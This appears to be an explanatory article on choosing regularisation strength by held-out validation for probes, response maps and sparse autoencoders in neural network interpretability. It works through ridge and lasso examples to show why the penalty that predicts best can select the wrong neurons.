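# Choosing regularisation strength by held-out validation when interpreting neural network components

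## Fitted models of network components and what a penalty does

Researchers who interpret a neural network often fit a second, much simpler model to its internal values. The network may have billions of parameters and no readable structure, while the second model might be a single weighted sum that predicts from those values whether the current word is a verb. If the sum predicts well, its weights suggest where in the network that information is. Most fits of this kind include a regularisation penalty, a term that counts against large or complicated solutions. Researchers usually choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on data not used in the fit. Statisticians developed this practice mainly for prediction. Researchers interpreting a network want to know what its parts do, and the penalty strength that gives the best predictions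 may be a poor choice for that purpose.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. The activation at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or part of a word). A neuron is one entry of that vector. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each entry, and the weighted sum of the entries measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a weight of one on its own entry and zero on the rest.

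*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "words of praise", but people need not have a word for a concept. A feature is the network's representation of a concept. In the simplest arrangement, every feature would have its own neuron, and some neurons come close to this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons in the Pythia family of language models that respond almost only to French text, or to code in the Go programming language. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases.

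The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data with sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours to illustrate a case with three features and two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each of the two neurons responds to at least two features. If one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. The scheme works only if features seldom occur together, because three equally strong features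 cancel and produce the same activation as none.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Three polysemantic neurons in one layer all respond to "social security" among other things, yet the sum of their values separates that phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whatever causes polysemanticity, inspecting neurons one at a time is often not enough, so researchers have to estimate directions or groups of neurons from data.

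### Three kinds of fit

A probe is a small supervised model, usually linear, that predicts a concept from activations. The researcher records the activation **a** for each of many inputs, labels each input y = 1 if the concept is present and y = 0 if not, and chooses weights **w** and an offset b to minimise

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | **a**ᵢ) + λ P(**w**), where p(y = 1 | **a**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**w**·**a** − b)).

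The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. P is the penalty and λ is its strength. The fitted weights define a direction, and their absolute sizes rank the neurons. A penalty is necessary because there are many weights and few labels. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) probed layers of 768 neurons and accepted any linguistic concept with at least 200 examples, so for concepts near that minimum the probe had more weights than training examples. A linear probe can then generally reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, and its weights are no guide to the network. A penalty cannot fix every failure. Shi and colleagues show that if a network stores two independent binary features in one number, as their difference, the best linear readout explains half the variance of each, however rare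 the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero approaches full recovery as the features become rarer, so a linear probe's poor performance is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

A smooth response map describes which inputs drive a unit. The method comes from neuroscience, where the unit is a living cell and the input is, for example, a flickering image, but the same regression applies to a unit in an artificial network. Huang, Ran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating smooth and sparse neural receptive fields with a flexible spline basis*, start from the linear model y = **w**·**x** + noise, where **x** is the recent stimulus and **w** holds one weight for each pixel and moment. The penalised fit minimises

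Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w**·**x**ᵢ)² + λ P(**w**).

In one simulation, the map had 30 time frames and 40 pixels, or 1,200 weights, and the simplest estimates still showed substantial background noise with four responses per weight. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights suppresses much of that noise. Wu, Deniz and colleagues (2018), in *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification*, explain that the squared error corresponds to an assumption that the noise is Gaussian, and the penalty to a prior belief about which maps are plausible. The prior has less influence as data accumulate. The map can also be a smooth function instead of a list of separate weights. *Multidimensional Adaptive Penalised Splines with Application to Neurons' Activity Studies* (2020) models the logarithm of a visual neuron's expected response as a smooth function of row, column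 and time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the encoder computes **z** = ReLU(M**a** + **b**), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder computes the reconstruction **â** = Mᵀ**z**. Each row of M is a dictionary direction, and each entry of **z** is the value of one latent, the hidden unit that goes with that direction. Training minimises, on average over activations,

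Σⱼ (aⱼ − âⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|.

Here the penalty applies to the values of the latents for each input, whereas in a probe or a response map it applies to the fitted weights. Without the penalty, the reconstruction can be perfect but useless. If the SAE has twice as many latents as there are neurons, for example, it can use one latent for each neuron's positive part and another for its negative part. The error is then zero, but the dictionary is just the original neurons again, including the polysemantic ones. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every row of M at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

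### What each penalty favours

Four penalties recur in this work. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, they are:

- L2, or ridge: λ Σⱼ wⱼ²
- L1, or lasso: λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|
- L0: λ × (the number of weights that differ from zero)
- smoothness: λ Σⱼ (wⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ)²

Suppose that two neurons always have identical values. Weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) then give identical predictions, and only the penalty distinguishes them. The L2 penalty is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so it spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. The L0 penalty is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so it concentrates the weight on one neuron. The L1 penalty is 2 for both, so it favours neither. When the neurons are similar but not identical, small accidents in the data determine how the weight is divided under L1.

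L1 and L2 also differ near zero. The slope of the L2 penalty is 2λwⱼ, which vanishes as a weight shrinks, so L2 makes weights small but almost never exactly zero. The slope of the L1 penalty has magnitude λ however small the weight is, so L1 sets a weight to zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit at a rate below λ. It also shrinks the remaining weights. Fan and colleagues accordingly describe L1 as suited to finding a few focused neurons and L2 to finding groups of correlated ones. The elastic net, which some probing work uses, combines both penalties.

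L0 expresses sparsity most directly but is the hardest to optimise. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and standard SAEs use L1 as a substitute. For probes, one can instead search over subsets of neurons, but a layer of 768 neurons has about 75 million subsets of three. Gurnee and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with a k-sparse probe, which can use at most k neurons, and choose those neurons with heuristics except when k is small.

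The smoothness penalty makes sense only when the weights have an order, such as across pixels or over time, which the neurons of a layer generally lack. The penalty is zero for a large constant map, which L2 would shrink, and large for an isolated spike. For a continuous map f, the equivalent penalty is λ times the integral of a squared derivative of f. *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (2025) gives this form for a derivative of any order r, where r = 1 penalises slope and r = 2 penalises curvature.

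### Penalty strength and the division of data

At λ = 0 the penalty disappears. As λ grows, the first three penalties drive every weight to zero, and the smoothness penalty flattens the map to a constant. Many software packages, including scikit-learn's logistic regression, instead use a parameter C that multiplies the data term. Minimising C × loss + penalty is the same as minimising loss + (1/C) × penalty, so C = 1/λ and a small C means a strong penalty. The effect of a given λ also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples. With 10,000 examples, the same λ is 10,000 times weaker relative to a summed loss than to an averaged one.

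λ must be chosen on data that were not used to fit the weights. Any penalty pulls the weights away from those that best fit the training data, so training error is always lowest at λ = 0. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set for each candidate λ, compare the candidates on a validation set (or on several in turn, which is cross-validation), and measure the chosen model once on a test set. The test set is necessary because the best validation score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Fan and colleagues split their examples 70/15/15 across the three sets, although they report a single fixed value of 0.01 for their penalty strengths. Huang and colleagues describe the more common routine in their field, which is to score a grid of settings on held-out data. They report performance on real neurons as the correlation between predicted and measured responses on a test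 set.

### Three aims that one setting may serve unequally

A researcher may want a fit that predicts well on new data, identifies the components that carry the signal, or gives the same result when repeated. With only two correlated neurons, a fit can meet one of these aims and fail another.

Let the values of both neurons have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.95. The label is a number equal to the value of neuron 1 plus independent noise of variance 4. Neuron 2 contributes nothing of its own, yet it predicts the label almost as well: the lowest achievable squared error is 4.00 from neuron 1 alone and 4.10 from neuron 2 alone. Now fit both weights to 100 examples with an L2 penalty, using the average squared error as the loss, and repeat the fit many times on fresh examples. For normally distributed values the standard formulas give approximately these results:

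| λ | Average weight on neuron 1 | Average weight on neuron 2 | Standard deviation of neuron 1's weight across repeats | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 4.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 4.15 |

Held-out validation would tend to favour a value near 0.1, which gives about a third of the weight to a neuron that plays no part in producing the label. The strongest penalty gives by far the most repeatable weights, but they make the two neurons look nearly interchangeable. With no penalty, the weights are right on average, but any single fit may be far off. Steadier weights do not make the ranking of the neurons more reliable. At all three strengths, the wrong neuron, neuron 2, ranks first in between a fifth and a quarter of the repeats, because the penalty shrinks the gap between the two weights and the fluctuations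 in that gap by about the same factor. An L1 penalty strong enough to keep only one neuron keeps the wrong one about as often. Increasing the data to 1,000 examples reduces the error rate to roughly one in a hundred.

If both neurons did carry the signal, dropping either would be a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can leave out important neurons that are redundant within the probing data. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish reading a feature's value accurately from recovering the direction that generates it. These claims need separate evidence, and neither establishes that the network uses the direction.

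Real probes show a similar gap. Fan and colleagues ranked the neurons of BERT, a language model, by several methods and trained an unpenalised classifier on the top 30 from each to predict parts of speech. Neurons from the L2 probe gave the highest accuracy, 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the L1 probe and 0.81 for random neurons. But the L2 probe shared at most 29% of its top neurons with any other method, while the L1 and elastic-net probes shared up to 64% of theirs. Agreement between methods does not prove that a ranking is correct, as Fan and colleagues accept, and the L1 and elastic-net probes might be expected to agree because both use an L1 term. The accuracy figures are still the weaker evidence, since 30 random neurons come within 14 points of the best selection.

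## How held-out error sets the penalty

A fixed validation set leaves fewer examples for fitting, which is a serious loss when a concept has only a few hundred labels. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by using each example for validation in one round and for fitting in the others, but it requires more fits. The procedure is the same for a probe, a response map or any other penalised regression.

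### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the last step.
2. Choose a grid of candidate values for λ, usually spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale (0.01, 0.1, 1 and so on).
3. Divide the remaining n examples at random into K folds of about equal size, often 5 or 10.
4. For each λ and each fold, fit the model on the other K − 1 folds and predict the labels in the fold left out.
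5. Average the squared errors over all n predictions. If **w**₋ₖ(λ) stands for the weights fitted without fold k, the result is CV(λ) = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w**₋ₖ(λ)·**a**ᵢ)², where i runs over the examples in fold k.
6. Take the λ with the smallest CV(λ), discard the weights from step 4, and refit on all n examples.
7. Score the refitted model once on the test set.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) follows this procedure to test whether the layers of robot-control models encode the identity of the object named in an instruction. For each layer and task, it selects λ for a ridge probe from a logarithmic grid between 0.001 and 10, using five-fold cross-validation on the training set. It then reports accuracy on samples not used in the fit. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a single split, which takes less computation. It trains L2-penalised logistic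 probes on 80% of the data, tries eight strengths from 0.25 to 32 at each layer, and keeps the one with the highest AUC on the other 20%.

AUC is the probability that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one. It depends only on the ranking, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Such shrinkage does change the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses the Brier score to select ridge probes that estimate how likely a language model is to succeed on a question, because the size of the prediction matters in that task as well as its rank. Choosing the penalty by AUC can give a different result from choosing it by Brier score on the same data.

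Using fewer folds (a smaller K) also tends to give a larger λ, because each fit in step 4 has only (K − 1)/K of the examples, and fewer examples call for a stronger penalty. Patrick and Mueller (2019), in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap*, measured this on data from 442 diabetes patients with 64 variables. They treated a fitted lasso model with 15 non-zero weights as the truth and simulated new responses from it. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where every fold is a single example, gave the weakest penalty and kept 24 variables, while three-fold cross-validation gave the strongest and kept 20.

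### Why the error curve is U-shaped

If we repeat a fit on many fresh training sets, the bias is the gap between the average fit and the truth, and the variance is the scatter of the individual fits around their average. For squared error, the expected error on new data is the sum of the noise in the labels, the squared bias and the variance. A stronger penalty raises the bias and lowers the variance.

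Take a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with mean zero and variance one. The label is a weighted sum of all of them, with variance 1, plus independent noise, also with variance 1. No probe can then have an expected error below 1. A researcher fits a ridge probe to 200 examples, using the average squared error as the loss. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, review formulas for ridge regression with many weights and many examples, and for this case the formulas become simple. Let q be the number of neurons divided by the number of examples, here ½. The average fitted weight is a fraction d of the true weight, where d solves

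λ = (1 − d)(1 − qd) / d,

and the expected error above the noise is ((1 − d)² + qd²) / (1 − qd²). The squared bias is (1 − d)², and the rest is variance.

| λ | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1.84 |

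Without a penalty, the probe has an error of 2, the same as predicting zero for every example. The weights are right on average, but their variance adds as much error as the learned signal removes. A small penalty removes much of the variance and adds almost no bias, so the error falls at first. Beyond λ = 0.5, the bias grows faster than the variance shrinks, and the error rises back towards 2.

In this setting the best λ equals q times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. The U-shape therefore depends on noisy labels and limited data. If the labels had no noise, the best λ would be zero. With 20,000 examples instead of 200, the best λ would be 0.005, and the unpenalised probe would have an error of 1.005, which tuning could barely reduce. Many probing data sets lie between these cases.

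### Shortcuts for ridge regression

Ridge regression needs only one fit for each λ to compute the leave-one-out cross-validation error, rather than n. Its predictions on the training examples are **ŷ** = H**y**, where H = A(AᵀA + nλI)⁻¹Aᵀ and A has one row of activations per example. The hat matrix H does not depend on the labels, so the predictions are linear in the labels. Any method with this property is called a linear smoother.

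Let ŷᵢ⁻ be the prediction for example i from a fit that leaves it out, with the total penalty nλ unchanged. Now put example i back, but replace its label by ŷᵢ⁻. The earlier fit passes exactly through this new point, so the point adds no error and the fit stays optimal. The prediction for example i is still ŷᵢ⁻, and because predictions are linear in the labels, it must also satisfy

ŷᵢ⁻ = ŷᵢ − Hᵢᵢyᵢ + Hᵢᵢŷᵢ⁻.

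Rearranging gives yᵢ − ŷᵢ⁻ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ). The left side is the leave-one-out error, and everything on the right comes from the ordinary fit. If Hᵢᵢ is 0.5, a training error of 0.4 means a leave-one-out error of 0.8.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each Hᵢᵢ by the average of the diagonal:

GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − df/n)², where df = tr H, the sum of the diagonal entries.

The quantity df is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how many weights the fit is free to use. If vⱼ is the variance of the activations along their j-th principal direction, then df = Σⱼ vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ). At λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 counts as 0.9 of a weight, and one with variance 0.01 counts as about 0.01. At λ = 0, every direction with any variance counts as a full weight. In the example above, df at λ = 0.5 is about 59, and GCV gives 0.71 / (1 − 59/200)² ≈ 1.41. This matches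 the error on new data, although GCV uses only the training set. Atanasov and colleagues note that the match becomes exact for independent examples as the numbers of weights and examples grow together.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses the leave-one-out shortcut to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from language-model activations. He compares the results with those of probes on static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions in training, uses ridge rather than logistic regression because ridge predictions are linear in the labels. The exact shortcut fails for logistic probes and the lasso because they are not linear smoothers, so researchers generally refit the model for every fold. In the lasso, the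 labels determine which weights are zero.

### The one-standard-error rule

The smallest value of CV(λ) is an estimate from noisy data, and nearby values of λ often do almost as well. The one-standard-error rule estimates the standard error of this minimum from the spread of the K fold errors, then picks the strongest penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the minimum. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to 1984 work on regression trees by Breiman and colleagues, where it made the selected trees simpler and more stable.

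The rule can strengthen the penalty substantially. In the ridge example, the standard error of an average over 200 held-out predictions is about 0.14, so the rule accepts errors up to about 1.55. This raises λ from 0.5 to just under 2 and cuts the effective degrees of freedom from 59 to about 30. Patrick and Mueller found a similar reduction for the lasso, where the rule kept about half as many variables as the minimum-error choice. In their simulation, the rule's penalties fell in or near the range where the chosen variables best matched the true ones, while those from minimum-error cross-validation were all too weak.

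Patrick and Mueller also asked how much training data would lead to the same penalty as the one-standard-error rule. They replaced the folds with random weights w between 0 and 1, fitted the lasso with each example weighted by w, and measured the error with the same example weighted by 1 − w. The average weight acts as the share of the data used for training, and a smaller share gives a larger λ. In the simulation, the rule matched a share of slightly under 23%, so the final model uses all the data but has a penalty suited to a sample less than a quarter as large. The figure for the ridge example is similar, since a λ just under 2 is best for about 52 examples, or 26% of 200. The share varies between datasets. In data on cognitive decline with 709 people and 348 variables, Patrick and Mueller found that the rule corresponded to 15%.

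They remark that there is "very little intuition" about the models the one-standard-error rule selects. *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Estimate the Effects of Musical Practice* (2018) calls the choice of one standard error ad hoc. The standard error depends on the noise in the labels and the number of examples, neither of which determines how many weights should be zero.

The one-standard-error rule is also statistically flawed because it ignores the correlation between the errors it compares. Suppose two penalties have cross-validated errors of 1.00 and 1.05, each with a standard error of 0.10. The rule treats them as tied, but both errors come from the same examples, and if the second penalty is worse by 0.04 to 0.06 in every fold, the difference is clear. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear-physics paper that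 uses cross-validation to decide how many resonances a measured spectrum contains, reports that the original rule finds significantly too few. A modified rule that allows for the correlation between candidates came close to the true density of resonances, although its threshold was chosen to make the estimate approximately unbiased. The original rule is best regarded as a convention for preferring simpler models. It can improve selection when minimum-error cross-validation keeps too many components, but it can also discard real ones.

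### What theory guarantees for the lasso

Most lasso theory assumes that λ is fixed in advance, often at a value that depends on the unknown noise level. In practice, λ is usually chosen from the data, and *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) notes that much less is known about this case. Chatterjee and Jafarov (2015), in *Prediction Error of Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved a bound on prediction error that requires almost no conditions on the inputs. But their proof covers a variant of two-fold cross-validation, and they left the commonly used version as an open problem.

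*Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (Homrighausen and McDonald, 2014) shows that the error of the cross-validated lasso approaches the error at the best λ, provided that the inputs are bounded and no input is a combination of the others. *Risk Consistency of Cross-Validation with Lasso-Type Procedures* (Homrighausen and McDonald, 2016) extends the analysis to K folds and to models with more weights than examples, and proves a convergence rate within a logarithmic factor of the rate for the best λ. In *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016) object that the 2016 result limits the grid to penalties strong enough to guarantee sparse fits, but cross-validation tends to choose weaker ones.

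Their own theorem allows a wide grid. Let p be the number of weights, of which s are truly non-zero. For normally distributed noise, the distance between the fitted and true weight vectors is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(s log p / n) × √(log(pn)).

The first factor is the best rate that any method can achieve in general. The second is how much choosing λ by cross-validation may worsen that rate. The same bound holds for prediction error, measured as the root-mean-square difference between fitted and true predictions. For 768 neurons and 10,000 examples, the second factor is about 4, which is small when comparing rates but not negligible in practice.

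The theorem requires several conditions:

- The examples are independent, and the true relation is linear with few non-zero weights.
- Activations vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so no neuron duplicates another, and extreme values are rare.
- The number of examples grows fast enough relative to s and p. For normally distributed activations, s(log p)⁷ + s² log p must grow more slowly than n.
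- The noise is a smooth, strictly increasing function of a normal variable.
- The folds have comparable sizes, and the grid has at most about log n values, including a good one.

Many probes fall outside these conditions. A yes-or-no label cannot have smooth noise of this kind, and the theorem covers squared error, not the logistic loss. With p = 768 neurons, (log p)⁷ is about 570,000, so the growth condition is hard to interpret for any particular data set. The theorem supports cross-validation as a general method for prediction but does not guarantee the result for an individual probe.

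Simulations give more direct support. Chetverikov and colleagues generated samples of 100 or 400 examples with 40, 100 or 400 variables and repeated each experiment 5,000 times. The cross-validated lasso's average error was very close to the lowest average error at any fixed λ. It was also usually much smaller than the error when λ came from a standard theoretical formula, even though they gave that formula the true noise level. Neither the theorem nor these low errors imply that the lasso selects the right variables. In one experiment, it typically kept between 5 and 30 variables when only 4 mattered.

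### When the folds are not independent

Cross-validation estimates error on new data only if the held-out fold is as unrelated to the training data as future data will be. Assigning tokens to folds at random breaks this condition when it splits a text between the training and held-out folds. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and an author, and in a language model the activation at each token depends on the tokens before it. A probe can learn quirks of a text from some of its tokens and appear to generalise when it is tested on the rest.

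This leakage distorts the choice of λ as well as the score. Suppose each of the 200 examples in the ridge table appears ten times with the same noise, and the researcher assigns the copies to folds at random. Nearly every held-out example then has copies in the training folds, so the cross-validated error is close to the training error in the table. It is lowest at λ = 0, at about 0.50, while the error on new data there is 2.00. Any dependence between tokens of the same text also biases the choice towards too weak a penalty, even though the tokens are not exact copies.

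The remedy is to assign whole texts to folds. *BrainWavLM* (2025) does this for its final evaluation, training ridge probes of a speech model on 26 stories and testing them on three others. The number of separate texts then matters more than the number of tokens, so ten thousand tokens from 20 texts may support only a rough choice of λ. Sometimes related items also need to stay together. Barenholtz points out that a random split of place names tests new places only in countries already seen in training, so he also holds out each of five continents in turn. Any standardisation of the activations should use means and standard deviations from the training folds alone.

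Generalised cross-validation has the same weakness. Atanasov and colleagues show that it fails for correlated examples and that earlier corrections can underestimate or overestimate the true error. They derive a corrected version that works if the label noise has the same correlations as the activations and the researcher knows those correlations.

A standard data set can also introduce dependence that goes unnoticed. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) examined linear probes for detecting seizures, applied to networks trained on brain recordings. At least 14 papers share a data protocol in which one of the two validation cases comes from the same person as a training case. The test set covers only two patients, and 206 of its 252 positive windows are extra, overlapping cuts of the same seizures, so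 the windows provide very few independent tests.

### Grid edges, flat curves and reused scores

If the best λ is the largest or smallest candidate, the minimum may lie outside the grid, in which case the researcher's choice of range has determined the penalty. Homrighausen and McDonald warn that too high a lower limit can exclude the best solutions. Researchers usually extend the grid and repeat the search. An optimum at the smallest λ is harmless only if held-out error has already levelled off there, as it does when data are plentiful. The right range also depends on whether the software sums or averages the loss.

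Extending the grid once may not be enough. Johny and Sankoorikal tuned each probe's learning rate together with its weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty. In their first search, 944 of 1,010 selected fits lay at an edge of the grid, and 864 still did in a wider search. Poor tuning had affected scientific conclusions. With one fixed training recipe, adapting a network to new recordings appeared to improve its probe by 9.2 points on one data set, but the gain fell to 1.7 points when they used the wider search for every probe. As a check, they fitted L2 logistic probes to full convergence in two settings, selecting C between 0.0001 and 100 on validation data, and again did not demonstrate an improvement.

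When the error curve is flat, models of very different complexity can predict about equally well. In the ridge example, λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 both have an expected error of about 1.46, only 0.04 above the minimum, but the effective degrees of freedom are 72 at the first value and 44 at the second. The random assignment of examples to folds can be enough to change which value is chosen. Averaging λ over repeated cross-validation runs, as *The L-test* (2025) does, reduces this source of variation but not the variation between data sets. *A Double Machine Learning Approach* suggests also repeating the analysis one standard error from the minimum in both directions, towards the simpler model and towards the more complex one. If the neurons of interest change within that range, held-out error does not determine which of them matter.

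The validation score used to select a setting is too favourable to report as the result. Suppose that probes on 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the researcher scores each on a separate set of 400 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, and the best of the 32 scores will average about 0.84. The bias is smaller if all the layers share one validation set, because their scores are then correlated, but it does not disappear. Searching over penalties as well as layers increases the bias. *Cross-lingual Calibration* makes both kinds of choice on one set of examples, using validation Brier score to select a penalty for every layer and then one layer for each model.

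When data are too scarce for a separate test set, researchers can avoid this bias with nested cross-validation. They measure performance on the outer folds and search for λ separately within the training data for each fold. *Excess Separability* does this, choosing λ on an inner split of the training folds. The layer should also be chosen without using the test data. Barenholtz selects it by validation within the training data for his main comparison and fixes it in advance for the tests on unseen continents.

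## Why the penalty that predicts best can select the wrong components

Even if the precautions described so far gave a researcher the exact expected error at every λ, the penalty with the lowest error would often keep too many components. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the lasso partly to make models easier to interpret, because ridge regression keeps every variable and a search over subsets can return a very different model after a small change in the data. For interpretation, the selected variables should be exactly those that carry the signal, which statisticians call support recovery. The lasso makes this hard to combine with good prediction because λ both excludes some variables and shrinks the weights of the rest.

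### Soft thresholding

The conflict is easiest to see in an orthogonal design, where the variables are uncorrelated across the examples. (A variable here is any input to the regression, such as the value of one neuron.) Scale each variable so that its squares sum to one, and let zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ, which is the weight that unpenalised least squares gives to variable j. The lasso objective then equals a constant plus

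Σⱼ [(zⱼ − wⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|],

so each weight has its own separate problem. For positive wⱼ, the slope of the bracket is 2(wⱼ − zⱼ) + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = zⱼ − λ/2. If zⱼ lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, no non-zero weight improves on zero. Writing t for λ/2, the solution is

ŵⱼ = sign(zⱼ) × max(|zⱼ| − t, 0).

This operation is called soft thresholding. With t = 2, a least-squares weight of 1.5 becomes 0, and a weight of 5 becomes 3. The lasso cannot exclude the small weight without also shrinking the large one.

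### Ten real effects among 1,000 variables

Suppose ten of 1,000 variables have a true weight of 10 and the other 990 have a true weight of zero. The label noise has variance one, so each zⱼ is the true weight plus independent standard normal noise, and one unit is one standard error. The prediction risk R(t) is the expected sum of squared differences between the fitted and true predictions. In this design, it equals the expected sum of squared errors in the weights.

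Each real variable contributes 1 + t², the variance of its estimate plus the squared bias from shrinkage. A noise variable contributes only when |zⱼ| exceeds t. If φ(t) is the standard normal density and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds t, the total is

R(t) = 10(1 + t²) + 990 × 2[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)],

and the expected number of noise variables in the selection is 990 × 2Q(t).

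| Threshold t | Noise variables kept | Risk from the 10 real variables | Risk from the 990 noise variables | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 314 | 20 | 149 | 169 |
| 1.95 | 51 | 48 | 13 | 61 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 3.7 | 0.2 | 147 | 0.02 | 147 |

The risk is lowest at a threshold of about t = 1.95, where the model includes all ten real variables and about 51 noise variables. At t = 3.7, the model includes exactly the ten real variables in about four repeats out of five, but the risk is more than twice as high. Raising the threshold from 1.95 to 3.7 removes 13 units of risk from the noise variables but adds 99 by shrinking the real ones more. Noise variables do little harm to prediction because soft thresholding shrinks their weights too. Those that enter at t = 1.95 have an average absolute weight of only 0.38.

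The difference in held-out error can also be tiny. With 10,000 examples, the two risks add about 0.006 and 0.015 to an average squared error of 1 that no model can avoid. Held-out error therefore differs by less than one per cent between a nearly perfect selection and one in which five out of six variables are noise.

### Why more data does not help

If the true weights stay fixed while the data grow, they become larger relative to their standard errors. In the example they are already far above the threshold, so the formula for R(t) does not change and R(t) is still smallest at t = 1.95. Each noise variable still has a 5% chance of entering the model, however many examples the researcher collects.

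The chance of a correct selection approaches one only if t grows without limit. But every real weight has a bias of t standard errors, so t must stay bounded for the errors in the weights to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, a property called root-n consistency. No choice of λ therefore gives the lasso both root-n consistency and a chance of correct selection that approaches one.

Choudhury and Das (2025) prove in *Asymptotic Theory of K-Fold Cross-Validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap* that the cross-validated λ grows more slowly than n, so the weights converge to the truth, and that λ/√n stays bounded. With a summed loss and variables of fixed variance, the threshold in standard errors is proportional to λ/√n, so it stays bounded too. The cross-validated lasso is therefore root-n consistent but does not recover the support. The proof assumes a fixed number of variables and folds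 and finite sixth moments, but it allows the noise variance to differ between examples and does not restrict the candidate values of λ.

They also validate a bootstrap method that refits the model to many perturbed versions of the data, choosing λ again each time. A researcher can use it to put confidence intervals around the weights of a cross-validated lasso, even though the pattern of zero weights is unreliable.

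This conflict was known much earlier. In *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) showed that the lasso and two related procedures, forward stagewise regression and Lars, are in general not consistent for variable selection when the tuning parameter is chosen for prediction accuracy. In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, Zou (2006) credits Meinshausen and Bühlmann with proving that choosing the λ that predicts best lets many noise variables into the model.

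Fang, Wang and Sun (2013), in *A note on selection stability*, set out five ranges of λ for a fixed number of variables. For the lasso with an averaged loss, they are:

| Size of λ as n grows | What the lasso selects |
|---|---|
| Far above a constant | Nothing |
| About a constant | A model with biased weights, which may omit real variables |
| Between 1/√n and a constant | Exactly the real variables, if correlations permit |
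| About 1/√n | All the real variables and a random set of noise variables |
| Far below 1/√n | Everything |

Choudhury and Das show that λ/√n is bounded under cross-validation when the loss is summed. For an averaged loss, this means λ is at most of order 1/√n, which rules out the middle row for cross-validation.

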